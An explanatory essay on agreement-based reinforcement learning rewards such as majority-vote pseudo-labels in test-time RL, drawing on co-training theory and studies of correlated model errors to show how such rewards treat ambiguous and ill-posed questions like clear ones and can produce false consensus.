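# Why agreement-based training signals favour ambiguous or ill-posed inputs

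## What are agreement-based training signals, and what makes an input ambiguous?

Agreement-based training signals reward a language model when its answer to a question matches other answers to the same question. Those answers may come from the same model, other models or human annotators. Developers use these signals when they have no correct answer to check against. The assumption is that separate attempts at a problem are more likely to agree on the right answer than on any particular wrong one, so agreement can stand in for correctness. This works well on much of school and competition mathematics. The effect is much less clear on questions with two acceptable answers, or none, because attempts at those can agree too.

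In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a rule scores them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. For reasoning problems, the rule usually compares the model's final answer with a known correct one and gives a score of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This score is called a reference-answer reward, and agreement-based signals replace it. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained a model with reference-answer rewards and no worked human solutions to imitate. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

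Checked answers can be too expensive to collect at scale, and *TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives clinical diagnostics and aerospace engineering as examples. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) adds that the problem gets worse as models improve, because fewer people can write a reliable answer key for questions at or above expert level. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different obstacle, which is that creative writing, open-ended questions and long interactions with software may have several valid outcomes. In the first two cases, an agreement reward is a stopgap for a missing answer key. When several outcomes are valid, there is no single correct answer, so spending more would not produce such a key.

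### One step of test-time reinforcement learning

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known method of this type, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). "Test-time" means that the model trains on the same questions it will later be tested on, without being given the correct answers. One training step on one question works as follows.

1. The model answers the question many times, with some randomness in each attempt. Each attempt is a sample, and the samples for one question form a group. Zuo and colleagues drew 64.
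2. A small program extracts the final answer from each sample. The reasoning that led there plays no part in the vote.
3. The program counts the answers and takes the most common one as the pseudo-label, which training then treats as if it were correct.
4. Every sample that matches the pseudo-label receives a reward of 1, and every other sample receives 0. This is the majority-vote reward.
5. The training algorithm raises the probability of the samples that matched and lowers the probability of the rest. To save computation, Zuo and colleagues used only 32 of the 64 samples here.

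In symbols, if the group gives answers a₁, …, a_N and â is the most common of them, sample i earns

r_i = 1 if a_i = â, and r_i = 0 otherwise.

The fraction of the group that gave â is the majority share, s. The average reward in the group is therefore s itself.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) points out in a footnote that the "majority" rule is really a plurality rule, because the most frequent answer wins even if most samples disagree with it. When Zuo and colleagues looked at an untrained base model on AIME 2024, the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions, but it still became the pseudo-label. A tie also produces a pseudo-label, because the published pseudo-code takes the first entry from a Python counter, which is whichever of the tied answers appeared first.

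Step 5 needs an algorithm that turns rewards into changes in the model. Zuo and colleagues mostly used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO does not use the raw reward. It uses the advantage, which is the sample's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).

If six samples in a group of ten match the pseudo-label, the mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each matching sample has an advantage of (1 − 0.6)/0.49 ≈ +0.82 and each of the others has (0 − 0.6)/0.49 ≈ −1.22. Training makes samples with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO applies the advantage to every token (word or word fragment) of a sample, so it reinforces the whole chain of reasoning along with the final answer, including any assumption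 the model added along the way. If all ten samples agree, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so these rewards don't change the model on that step. GRPO also caps the size of each update, and many versions add a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier copy of the model.

Agreement-based training can improve a model's accuracy, even though the model seems to be grading its own answers. Zuo and colleagues raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model built for mathematics, from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 without showing it any correct answers. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same model fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Zhao and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on the same mathematics problems twice, once with reference answers and once with the most common answer in place of the reference. Both runs raised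 its score on the MATH500 benchmark from 54.4% to 63.6%.

All of these are benchmark questions, though. Somebody wrote each one, solved it and recorded a single answer, which the experimenters then hid from the training process. Writing an answer key also checks the question, because a person who tries to solve a problem with a missing number will usually notice. Training on questions taken directly from users avoids the work of writing a key, but it also skips this check.

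### Other rewards in the same family

TTRL took its vote from self-consistency, an older technique that involves no training. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed having a model answer a question several times and keeping the most common answer. With 40 samples per question, this raised the accuracy of the language model PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. TTRL added the step of feeding the winning answer back as a reward.

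Some methods use graded rewards instead of a majority vote. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces EMPO, which groups samples by meaning and rewards each one by the fraction of all samples that share its meaning. If ten samples split 6–3–1, samples in the three groups receive 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, where TTRL would give them 1, 0 and 0. Grouping by meaning also makes the method usable on free-form answers, which an exact-match vote handles badly.

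Other methods use votes from more than one model. *Wisdom of the Crowd* (2025) describes a scheme in which different models vote together, with more weight for models whose own samples agree with each other, and each model is rewarded for matching the collective answer. In *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), a model's pseudo-label comes only from a separately trained model, and its samples are rewarded for matching that model's most common answer. The hope is that two models from different families make different mistakes.

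Confidence rewards replace the vote with a measure of how decided the model is within one answer. Zhao and colleagues rewarded their model for "self-certainty", which measures how far its next-token probabilities are from an even spread over the vocabulary. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, rewarded low entropy, which is nearly the same because entropy falls as the probabilities concentrate on a few tokens. He and colleagues distinguish these certainty-based methods from ensemble-based ones, such as voting, which measure agreement across several answers. But they conclude that both sharpen preferences the model already had, and they report that accuracy under either kind tends to rise and then fall in long training.

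Many systems that generate their own questions also base the reward on the majority vote. In these systems, one model (the proposer) writes problems for another (the solver) to answer.

### Four kinds of input

Wang and colleagues justify voting among sampled answers, or self-consistency, by arguing that a complex problem has many routes to its one correct answer. They restrict the method to problems whose final answer comes from a fixed set. Clear questions meet these assumptions even when they are hard, but ambiguous and ill-posed questions do not.

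A clear question has one correct answer, which the model usually finds. A hard question also has one, but the model often misses it. An ambiguous question has two or more reasonable readings or acceptable answers. An ill-posed question has no determinate answer because a condition is missing or the conditions contradict each other, as when a rectangle has sides of 3 and 4 and an area of 15. The table gives an example of each, with an invented but plausible vote of ten samples from a modest model. The last column shows the advantage of a sample that matches the pseudo-label, then the advantage of one that does not.

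| Kind | Question | Correct answer | Vote | Pseudo-label | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | What is 17 + 26? | 43 | 43 (nine), 33 (one) | 43 | +0.33 / −3.00 |
| Hard | How many zeros stand at the end of 1 × 2 × 3 × … × 100? | 24 | 20 (six), 24 (three), 21 (one) | 20 | +0.82 / −1.22 |
| Ambiguous | How many days are there between 3 March and 10 March? | 7, 6 or 8, depending on which end dates count | 7 (six), 6 (three), 8 (one) | 7 | +0.82 / −1.22 |
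| Ill-posed | A train leaves at 9:00 for a town 120 km away. When does it arrive? | None, since the speed is missing | 11:00 (six), 10:30 (two), 10:12 (one), "cannot be determined" (one) | 11:00 | +0.82 / −1.22 |

In the hard question, six samples count the multiples of 5 up to 100 and answer 20, missing the second factor of 5 in each of 25, 50, 75 and 100. Three samples include those factors, and training lowers the probability of their correct answer. In the ambiguous question, none of the samples contains a mistake. Six subtract the dates, three count only the days in between, and one counts both end dates as well. Training still lowers the probability of the last two readings as if they were errors.

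The train question has the oddest outcome. Most samples assume a speed of 60 km/h, a round number that makes the division easy, and answer 11:00. A default answer is one like this, which samples share out of habit regardless of what the question provides. One sample notices that the speed is missing and declines to give a time. It is the only good response of the ten, but it receives the same −1.22 as the samples that assumed 80 or 100 km/h.

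The last three rows have identical rewards and identical advantages, though the winning answer is wrong in the first, one of three acceptable answers in the second, and made up in the third. The clear question has different numbers only because its majority share is 0.9 instead of 0.6. The formula depends only on which samples match the most common answer. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that majority voting reduces a distribution of answers to a single winner and discards the rest, including how the losing votes were split. A reference-answer reward would at least have separated the hard question from the others, by rewarding the three samples that answered 24. For the train question, it could not have rewarded any sample unless the answer key included "cannot be determined".

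Drawing more samples does not help much either. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, split the error in a pseudo-label into two parts. One part comes from chance, because a small group of samples may happen to favour an answer that the model does not favour overall. Larger groups reduce this part. The other part remains when the model's most common answer is wrong, and they argue that it generally cannot be identified without outside supervision. On the zeros question, a thousand samples would give a more precise estimate of the 60%, but the pseudo-label would still be 20.

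The four kinds need different fixes. Whether a question is hard depends on the model, and the zeros question may be easy for a better one. But improving the model does not supply the train's missing speed or settle which days the person asking about March wanted to count. If training moves the zeros question from six votes for 20 to ten for 24, the model has learned something. If it moves the train question from six votes for 11:00 to ten for 11:00, the result is a false consensus, meaning high agreement on a wrong answer or on one answer to a question that has no single answer. After training, the majority share is 1 in both cases.

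So the reward rule does not depend on the kind of question, but its effects still differ between kinds because their votes tend to be distributed differently, and the votes decide the rewards. The clear question in the table has the highest average reward, at 0.9 against 0.6 for the others. The order may change if questions are compared by how strongly they change the model, or by which ones a system chooses when it writes its own.

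## When does agreement show that an answer is right?

The mathematical case for trusting a majority dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published an essay on the probability of majority decisions. His result, now called the jury theorem, concerns a group voting between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter picks the correct option with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with a probability that approaches 1. With p = 0.6, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 voters about 98%.

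If p is below one half, each added pair of voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong, so the best jury has a single member. A large majority is therefore good evidence that an answer is right only if we already have reason to think that the voters do better than a coin toss on this question.

### Many samples from one model

Once the model and the question are fixed, samples from a language model are independent of each other, as Condorcet's theorem requires. But all the samples for a question share the same probability p of being right, and p differs from question to question. Suppose a model is right on 60% of its samples overall, and every question has two possible answers. If p is 0.6 on every question, a large enough vote will be right almost every time. If p is 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.3 on the other half, the vote will be right on almost all of the first half and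 wrong on almost all of the second, so it will score about 50%, which is worse than taking a single sample.

Wang and colleagues, whose analysis of majority-vote pseudo-labels splits their error into two parts, worked this out for the two-answer case. They define the population majority as the answer the model would give most often over unlimited samples. Let V be the probability that a vote of m samples elects a different answer from the population majority. V measures sampling variation. The probability that the pseudo-label is wrong is then

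- V, if the population majority is right;
- 1 − V, if the population majority is wrong.

When the population majority is wrong, an unrepresentative draw is the only way to get a correct pseudo-label. And larger groups make such draws rare, because

V ≤ exp(−2m(p − ½)²).

Suppose each sample is right 40% of the time and the group has 64 samples. Then (p − ½)² is 0.01, the exponent is −1.28, and V is at most 0.28. The vote picks the wrong answer with probability at least 0.72, compared with 0.60 for a single sample. The bound is loose, since a direct calculation shows that the right answer wins outright in only about 4% of votes and ties in another 3%. With 256 samples, the bound implies that the pseudo-label is wrong with probability above 0.99.

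With p = 0.6, the same formula caps the chance of a wrong pseudo-label at 0.28. In both cases the model typically splits about 60–40, so the vote count doesn't reveal which case applies. Across a set of questions, the error rate of the pseudo-labels settles at the fraction of questions whose population majority is wrong. When Wang and colleagues compared groups of 16, 32 and 64 samples on a set of American competition problems, the larger groups gave steadier pseudo-labels and improvement during training. The bound predicts this benefit, which concerns only sampling variation.

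The condition is easier to meet when there are more than two possible answers, because the right answer then only needs to be more common than any single wrong one. If 40% of samples are right and the other 60% are spread evenly over six wrong answers, each wrong answer gets 10%, and a vote over 64 samples will almost always pick the right one. This is partly why voting suits competition mathematics, where slips in a long calculation tend to lead to many different numbers. Having more possible answers helps less when most mistakes lead to the same one, as in the question about the zeros at the end of 100 factorial, where a tempting shortcut leads most of the wrong samples to 20.

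### Two views and the theory of co-training

One remedy is to take the second opinion from a different source. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, studied this idea by training a program to recognise the home pages of university courses. Each page had two kinds of evidence, which they called views: the words on the page and the words in links to it from other pages. They assumed that either view alone would be enough to classify the page, given enough labelled examples.

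Blum and Mitchell trained a program to identify course pages in a collection of 1,051 web pages from four computer science departments, giving it only 12 labelled pages in each run. The program trained one classifier on the words on each page and another on the words in links to it. In each round, each classifier picked the unlabelled page it was most confident was a course page and the three it was most confident were not, and the program added these pages, with those labels, to the training data for both. After 30 rounds, the page-word classifier had an error rate of 6.2%, compared with 12.9% when trained on the 12 labelled pages alone. The link-word classifier's error rate fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%, while that of the two combined fell from 11.1% to 5.0%. Labelling every page "not a course page" gives an error rate of 22%. The classifiers' error rates are averages over five runs on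 one small collection, and Blum and Mitchell asked for further experiments.

Their theory of when such an exchange should help assumes above all that the two views are independent given the true label. Among real course pages, the link words must give no further clue to the page words, and the same must hold among other pages. The link-word classifier will mislabel some pages, but under this assumption its mistakes are unrelated to the page words among pages with the same true label, so a learner with enough pages can average them out. If the mistakes instead occur mostly on one kind of page, such as the pages of research groups, the page-word classifier will learn to repeat them. Blum and Mitchell proved that with independent views, and a type of classifier that can be learned despite random label noise, unlabelled data can raise a weak starting predictor to any desired accuracy. They added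 that such a strong conclusion makes the independence assumption look less plausible.

Three years later, Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, turned agreement into a numerical guarantee. Under the same independence assumption, anything that one classifier's output reveals about the other's must come through the true label. Two classifiers that agree often, and whose outputs vary, must therefore both be tracking the label. Let d be how often the first classifier gives some other label when the second gives label i. With enough data to ignore sampling error, the first classifier's error rate on items that truly have label i is at most

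d / (1 − 2d), provided that d is below one half for every label.

Suppose each classifier errs independently on 5% of items, and the two labels are equally common. The classifiers then disagree on 9.5% of items, and the formula guarantees an error rate of at most 11.7%. This bound is more than double the true rate, but calculating it requires no answer key. If the classifiers leave some items unlabelled, the guarantee covers only the items they label.

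#### What rules out two constant classifiers

Two classifiers can always agree and still be useless, for example if both label every page a course page. Blum and Mitchell list four pairs that agree perfectly under their assumptions: the correct pair, the same pair with its labels swapped, the pair that always answers yes and the pair that always answers no. Agreement on unlabelled pages isn't enough to tell the correct pair from the other three.

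Dasgupta and colleagues exclude the constant pairs by applying their condition to each label separately. The second classifier must use each label often enough to give a reliable estimate, and when it uses a label, the first must agree more than half the time. A classifier that always outputs yes fails this test for "no". The swapped pair passes, so a few labelled examples are needed to determine which label is which. Blum and Mitchell instead require the starting predictor to output yes on a reasonable share of pages, and those pages must be more likely than pages in general to be course pages. A predictor that always outputs yes only matches the general rate, and one with swapped labels falls below it, so both fail.

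Both solutions use some outside information, even if it is only a dozen labelled pages. The majority-vote reward in TTRL doesn't require any, so a model that answered 7 to every question would receive the full reward on every sample. In practice, TTRL relies on the starting model's existing skill instead of labelled pages, which works only where the model has that skill.

#### Weaker assumptions

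Real views are rarely independent, as Abney (2002) argued in *Bootstrapping*. Abney replaced the independence assumption with a weaker one, a limit on how strongly the views may depend on each other. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (Wang and Zhou, 2017) reports that Balcan and colleagues later relaxed the assumption further, requiring only a property called expansion when each view supports a sufficiently accurate classifier. Expansion roughly means that there are always enough items on which one view is confident and the other is not yet.

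All of these results require classifiers that could have disagreed. Wang and Zhou prove that co-training can improve two classifiers when their initial disagreement is large compared with their error rates. They also prove that disagreement and error level off after a number of rounds, which matches the common experience that co-training eventually stops helping. If no disagreement remains, the method becomes self-training, in which a model learns from its own labels. Rewarding agreement therefore makes agreement less informative, because it reduces the disagreement between the models. If two models give the same answer after long training on each other's answers, their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right than if they had agreed before that training.

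### What shared errors cost

Agreement between two classifiers is stronger evidence that a label is right when their errors are independent. For example, two classifiers might each choose between two labels and each err on 20% of items. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of items and both are wrong on 4%. They therefore agree on 68% of items, and 4/68, or 5.9%, of the agreed labels are wrong. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on everything and 20% of the agreed labels are wrong, which is the same error rate as using one classifier alone.

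Cases in between follow from a formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use for two models judging the same claims. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then both are wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With both error rates at 20%, this is 0.04 + 0.16ρ.

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Items on which the classifiers agree | Agreed labels that are wrong |
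|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 5.9% |
| 0.25 | 76% | 10.5% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 14.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 20% |

Each classifier has the same accuracy in every row. As the classifiers' errors become more alike, they agree more often, but the labels they agree on are less likely to be correct. A reward for agreement would therefore be highest, on average, for the pair whose agreed labels are least accurate.

### Why independence fails first on ambiguous and ill-posed questions

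A model's answer depends partly on the question and partly on the model's habits. When the question is clear, its content mostly determines the answer. People adding 17 and 26 may slip, but the sum is fixed, so their answers tend towards 43, and they have no strong reason to make the same mistake. When the question gives less information, the answer depends more on habits, which models with similar training share.

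The train question is an extreme case. Nothing in it favours 11:00 over 10:30, yet two separate models with the spread of answers in the earlier table would match 42% of the time. The zeros question does have an answer, but two models with the spread given for it would match only slightly more often, 46% of the time.

Co-training theory assumes that the true label explains all the agreement between views. An ill-posed question has no true label, so any agreement beyond coincidence must have another cause, such as a shared preference for round numbers. An ambiguous question rules out most answers but still allows more than one reading. Models that all subtract the dates will agree on 7 for the March question, which shows that this reading is the usual one but not that the other readings are mistaken. Human annotators share such habits too, and they may also aim for the answer they expect others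 to give if they are paid to match.

Drawing more samples from one model doesn't provide independent views. Blum and Mitchell give an example of a data set in which the two views are always identical, so the second adds no information. Two samples from one model are close to this case because they come from the same weights and the same question, and differ only in the random choices made during generation. Some methods rephrase the question to create a second view, but the same model still answers it, and if the original question leaves out a speed needed for the answer, the rephrased one does too.

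### How correlated are the errors of different models?

Models from different developers should share fewer errors, since they differ in design and at least partly in training data. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. Across 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, the rate was 42%, against about 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even after accounting for company and architecture.

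Models could also agree on wrong answers for reasons other than shared training. Exam writers design wrong options to be tempting, so even two unrelated test-takers would choose the same wrong option more often than chance. If the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the correct answer and the analysis will count it as a shared error. This should matter most for the most accurate models, because they make fewer real errors and such cases make up a larger share of the errors counted.

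*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even stronger pattern on a legal benchmark. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. The 87% figure is better evidence of shared errors than this gap, because weaker models can lower a vote's accuracy even when their errors are independent. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but at least one of 15 random guessers choosing among four options would be right about 98.7% of the time, so this result doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the group "knows" the answer.

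The figure for forecasting is higher, but it is on a different scale. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Excluding questions whose outcomes the models might have seen in training barely changed the result (0.78). Part of this correlation comes from the events themselves, since a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so the gap between people and models on these questions could be smaller.

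Gorbett and colleagues found much lower correlations when they had 15 open-weight models judge whether fixed claims were true, with an average of 0.25 between errors on false claims for the models' written answers. This is compatible with the 60% that Kim and colleagues found, because Gorbett and colleagues measured whether two models fail on the same claims, while Kim and colleagues measured whether two models that have both failed choose the same wrong answer. For a false majority to form on a question with many possible answers, models must fail on the same question and also choose the same wrong answer.

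In the two-classifier example, a correlation of 0.25 between the classifiers' errors leaves 10.5% of agreed labels wrong. That is nearly twice the figure for independent errors but about half the 20% error rate of either classifier alone, so a second model is still worth consulting on questions that have answers.

Choosing that model from another family may help little by itself. Gorbett and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a true-or-false verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs across families, but the share of false claims that both accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%, compared with 9.8% within them). With another type of probe, that share was slightly higher across families (8.9%, compared with 8.4%). It ranged from 0.5% to 29% for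 individual pairs, mostly because some models were more accurate than others. Adding many models also provides less independent information than their number suggests. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Kohli that a panel of nine leading models used as judges provided only about as much independent information as two votes.

In just over half of the pairs of models they tested on written answers, the two models defaulted to yes so often that their error rates on false claims added up to more than 100%. Two such models must accept some of the same false claims, whatever the correlation between their errors.

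All of these measurements come from questions with a recorded answer or outcome, because researchers need one to count errors. They can't measure correlated error on the train question, which has no correct arrival time. The argument that independence fails first on such questions therefore rests on the reasoning about shared habits, and the yes-bias supports it indirectly.

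## In what sense do ambiguous inputs earn more than clear ones?

Ambiguous inputs earn less reward on average than clear ones. Under a majority-vote reward, a question's average reward equals the share of samples that give the most common answer, so a question on which nine samples in ten agree earns 0.9 and one with a 6–3–1 split earns 0.6. But the split question leaves the model more reward to gain and produces a larger update. An agreement reward can also be higher than a reference-answer reward would have been on the same samples, and this happens on hard and ill-posed questions as well as ambiguous ones.

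These comparisons hold only if the sampled answers to the ambiguous question disagree. If nearly all of them rest on the same interpretation, the majority share is as high as for a clear question, and both questions receive the same reward.

### Reward level and remaining gain

A group's average reward reaches its maximum of 1 when all its samples agree, so training can add at most 1 − s. In the earlier table of four questions, that is 0.1 for 17 + 26 and 0.4 for each of the other three. Getting the full gain means losing two acceptable readings on the March question and, on the train question, the one reply that points out the missing speed.

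Graded rewards rank the questions in the same order. EMPO sets each sample's reward to the fraction of the group that shares its meaning, so the average reward is the sum of the squares of the meanings' shares, which is 0.82 for a 9–1 split and 0.46 for a 6–3–1 split.

An input can have a large remaining gain and still produce a small training step. Ten samples with ten different answers have a remaining gain of 0.9, more than an even split between two answers, but they usually produce a smaller update.

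### The size of the update

In a group with majority share s, a fraction s of the samples has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. The mean reward is s and the standard deviation is √(s(1 − s)). Putting these into GRPO's formula gives the advantage of a winning sample, meaning one that matches the pseudo-label, and of a losing one:

A_win = (1 − s) / √(s(1 − s)) = √((1 − s)/s)

A_lose = (0 − s) / √(s(1 − s)) = −√(s/(1 − s))

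The mean absolute advantage is a simple measure of the whole group's update. Winners contribute s × √((1 − s)/s) to it, and losers contribute (1 − s) × √(s/(1 − s)). Both products equal √(s(1 − s)), so the mean is 2√(s(1 − s)).

Some variants of GRPO, such as Dr. GRPO, subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. Winners then get an advantage of 1 − s and losers get −s, so the mean absolute advantage is 2s(1 − s).

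| Majority share s (also the average reward) | Remaining gain | Winner's advantage | Loser's advantage | Mean absolute advantage | The same without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | no losers | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.33 | −3.00 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.87 | 0.375 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.00 | −0.33 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

With or without the division, the mean absolute advantage is largest when half of the samples match the pseudo-label and zero when all of them do. It is the same when 90% match as when 10% do, so by this measure a question on which nine of ten samples agree gets an update of the same size as one on which no two agree. In both cases, half of the total absolute advantage falls on a single sample. The update makes that sample less likely in the first case, because it disagrees with the pseudo-label, and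 more likely in the second, because it is the only one that matches.

The update also depends on how the samples differ from each other, which the mean absolute advantage doesn't measure. Bay and Yearick (2026) showed in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that one GRPO step on a question exactly equals a difference between two averages, multiplied by √(s(1 − s)), or by s(1 − s) without the division. The difference is the average change to the model that would make the rewarded samples more likely, minus the same average for the unrewarded samples. They proved this for answers that a checker marks right or wrong, but the proof requires only that each reward is 0 or 1, so it also holds for votes. The result describes a step before GRPO's cap and drift penalty take effect.

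An even split gives the largest multiplier but not always the largest update, because the update also depends on how much the winning and losing samples differ. If their reasoning is almost the same and only the last line differs, the update may be small.

The pressure on individual answers follows from the same algebra. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) derived it in *The Race Is Decided Early!* for a simplified model that chooses among a fixed set of one-token answers, each with its own adjustable score. The winning answer's score rises in proportion to √(s(1 − s)). Each losing answer's score falls in proportion to its share of the votes, so the runner-up loses most. On the March question, the winning answer of 7 gains 0.49 units, while 6, the answer from the second most common reading, loses 0.37 and 8 loses 0.12.

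The claim that split groups produce larger updates also has some experimental support. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained language models to act over several turns in tasks such as planning and web navigation. They sorted training inputs into six equal bins by how much the reward varied between attempts at the same input. The part of the update that came from the reward grew steadily from the lowest-variance bin to the highest. For a reward of 0 or 1, this variance is s(1 − s), which is largest at an even split. Their rewards measured task success, not agreement, so the result supports the general relation but does not directly test voting.

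They also found that penalty terms, such as the penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model, contributed about the same amount to the update in all six groups. A unanimous question can therefore still change the model slightly if the training method includes such a penalty.

### Does dividing by the standard deviation favour weak majorities?

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What If Consensus Lies?* that the division amplifies weak majorities. They derive the winner's advantage, √((1 − s)/s), which is large when s is small. A few samples can then have a disproportionate influence on the update, which is harmful if their shared answer is wrong. Their method therefore withholds the positive reward when the majority is weak.

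Research on GRPO's "difficulty bias" offers a different account, in which the division gives extra weight to both very easy and very hard questions, at the expense of those in the middle. For votes, that would mean extra weight for strong majorities as well as weak ones.

The two accounts are compatible because the difficulty bias concerns the scaling of every advantage in a group, while Yan and colleagues look only at the winning samples. Dividing by √(s(1 − s)) multiplies all of a group's advantages by the same factor, which is 2 at s = 0.5 and rises symmetrically to 3.33 at both 0.1 and 0.9. A winning sample's advantage before the division is 1 − s, or 0.9 at s = 0.1 and 0.1 at s = 0.9. The division raises these to 3.00 and 0.33, so the first remains nine times as large as the second.

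A weak majority also has few winners. In a group of ten, one winner with an advantage of 3 contributes 3 in total, while five winners with an advantage of 1 contribute 5. The division therefore gives each winner in a weak majority a large advantage without making the group count for more than an evenly split one.

Dividing by the standard deviation also narrows the gap between split and clear questions. A question at s = 0.5 has 1.7 times the mean absolute advantage of one at s = 0.9 with the division, and 2.8 times without it. Removing the division, the usual fix for the difficulty bias, would therefore concentrate an agreement reward more on evenly split questions.

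Bay and Yearick estimated how much the difficulty bias matters on real questions using Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems that records how often the model Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. In the limit of very large groups, problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would account for 24.7% of the total update with the division and 13.9% without it. Problems solved 40–60% of the time would account for 17.5% with the division and 22.8% without it.

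These shares come from applying the formula to recorded solve rates, not from training a language model. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share of the extreme problems rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%. Small groups weaken the bias because attempts at a very easy or very hard problem are often all correct or all wrong, which produces no update. This protection covers both kinds of problem when rewards use reference answers, but it mostly disappears for very hard problems when votes replace the answer key.

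### Votes on questions with no correct answer

With a reference-answer reward, every sample in a group with no correct answer gets a reward of 0. Every advantage is then 0, so the reward produces no update for that question. A vote, however, always has a winner, even if the winner is one of ten answers with one vote each.

Suppose ten samples use ten different speeds for the train and give ten different arrival times. The majority share is 0.1, and the tie-break picks one time even though nothing in the question or the samples favours it over the others. That answer gets an advantage of 3.00, and the other nine get −0.33. In a group of 64 different answers, the chosen answer's advantage would be √63, or about 7.9.

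If the tie-break is random, each answer has a one-in-ten chance of +3.00 and a nine-in-ten chance of −0.33, so these advantages average to zero. But training uses only one draw, so the step moves the model towards an arbitrary arrival time, and later votes use answers sampled from the changed model.

Ten samples are likely to all differ only if there are many plausible answers. If the model chose among 100 equally likely times, all ten samples would differ in about 63% of groups. With only ten equally likely times, this would happen in about 0.04% of groups. The most common answer would then have a share of 0.27 on average, although its true probability is 0.1, because it is whichever answer happened to repeat most. It would typically have two or three votes, giving it an advantage of 2.00 or 1.53 respectively.

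The formulas therefore apply to the share seen in the group, which can differ from the model's underlying probabilities. Reference-answer rewards have a similar distortion. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that, in groups that produce an update, the estimated advantage of a correct answer is too low on average for hard questions and too high for sufficiently easy ones. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the error. For example, if a model solves a question 5% of the time, the formula gives correct answers an advantage of 4.36, but a correct answer in a group of eight can get at most √7, or about 2.65.

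A majority vote can produce an update where an answer key would not. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) examined a batch of 256 mathematics questions with 16 samples each from Qwen3-4B-Base. In 164 groups, the samples included both right and wrong answers. The other 92 groups, or 36%, would produce no update under a reference-answer reward. They note that the majority vote often still produces one for these groups, but they give no figure. Some of the 92 must produce no update under either reward, since samples that are all correct also agree with each other.

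Problems that a model never solves show the difference between an answer key and a vote more clearly. In Big-Math, Llama-3.1-8B failed all 64 attempts at 4.0% of the problems. Scoring those attempts against an answer key would produce no update, however they were grouped. Scoring them by vote would produce an update unless every sample in the group gave the same wrong answer.

A majority-vote reward averages at least as much as a reference-answer reward on the same samples, because the pseudo-label is the most common answer and the correct answer can never have a larger share than s. The two are equal when the majority is right, as on 17 + 26, where both average 0.9. On the question about zeros at the end of 100 factorial, the vote gives an average of 0.6, while the answer key would give 0.3. On the train question, the vote gives 0.6, while a key with the answer "cannot be determined" would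 give 0.1.

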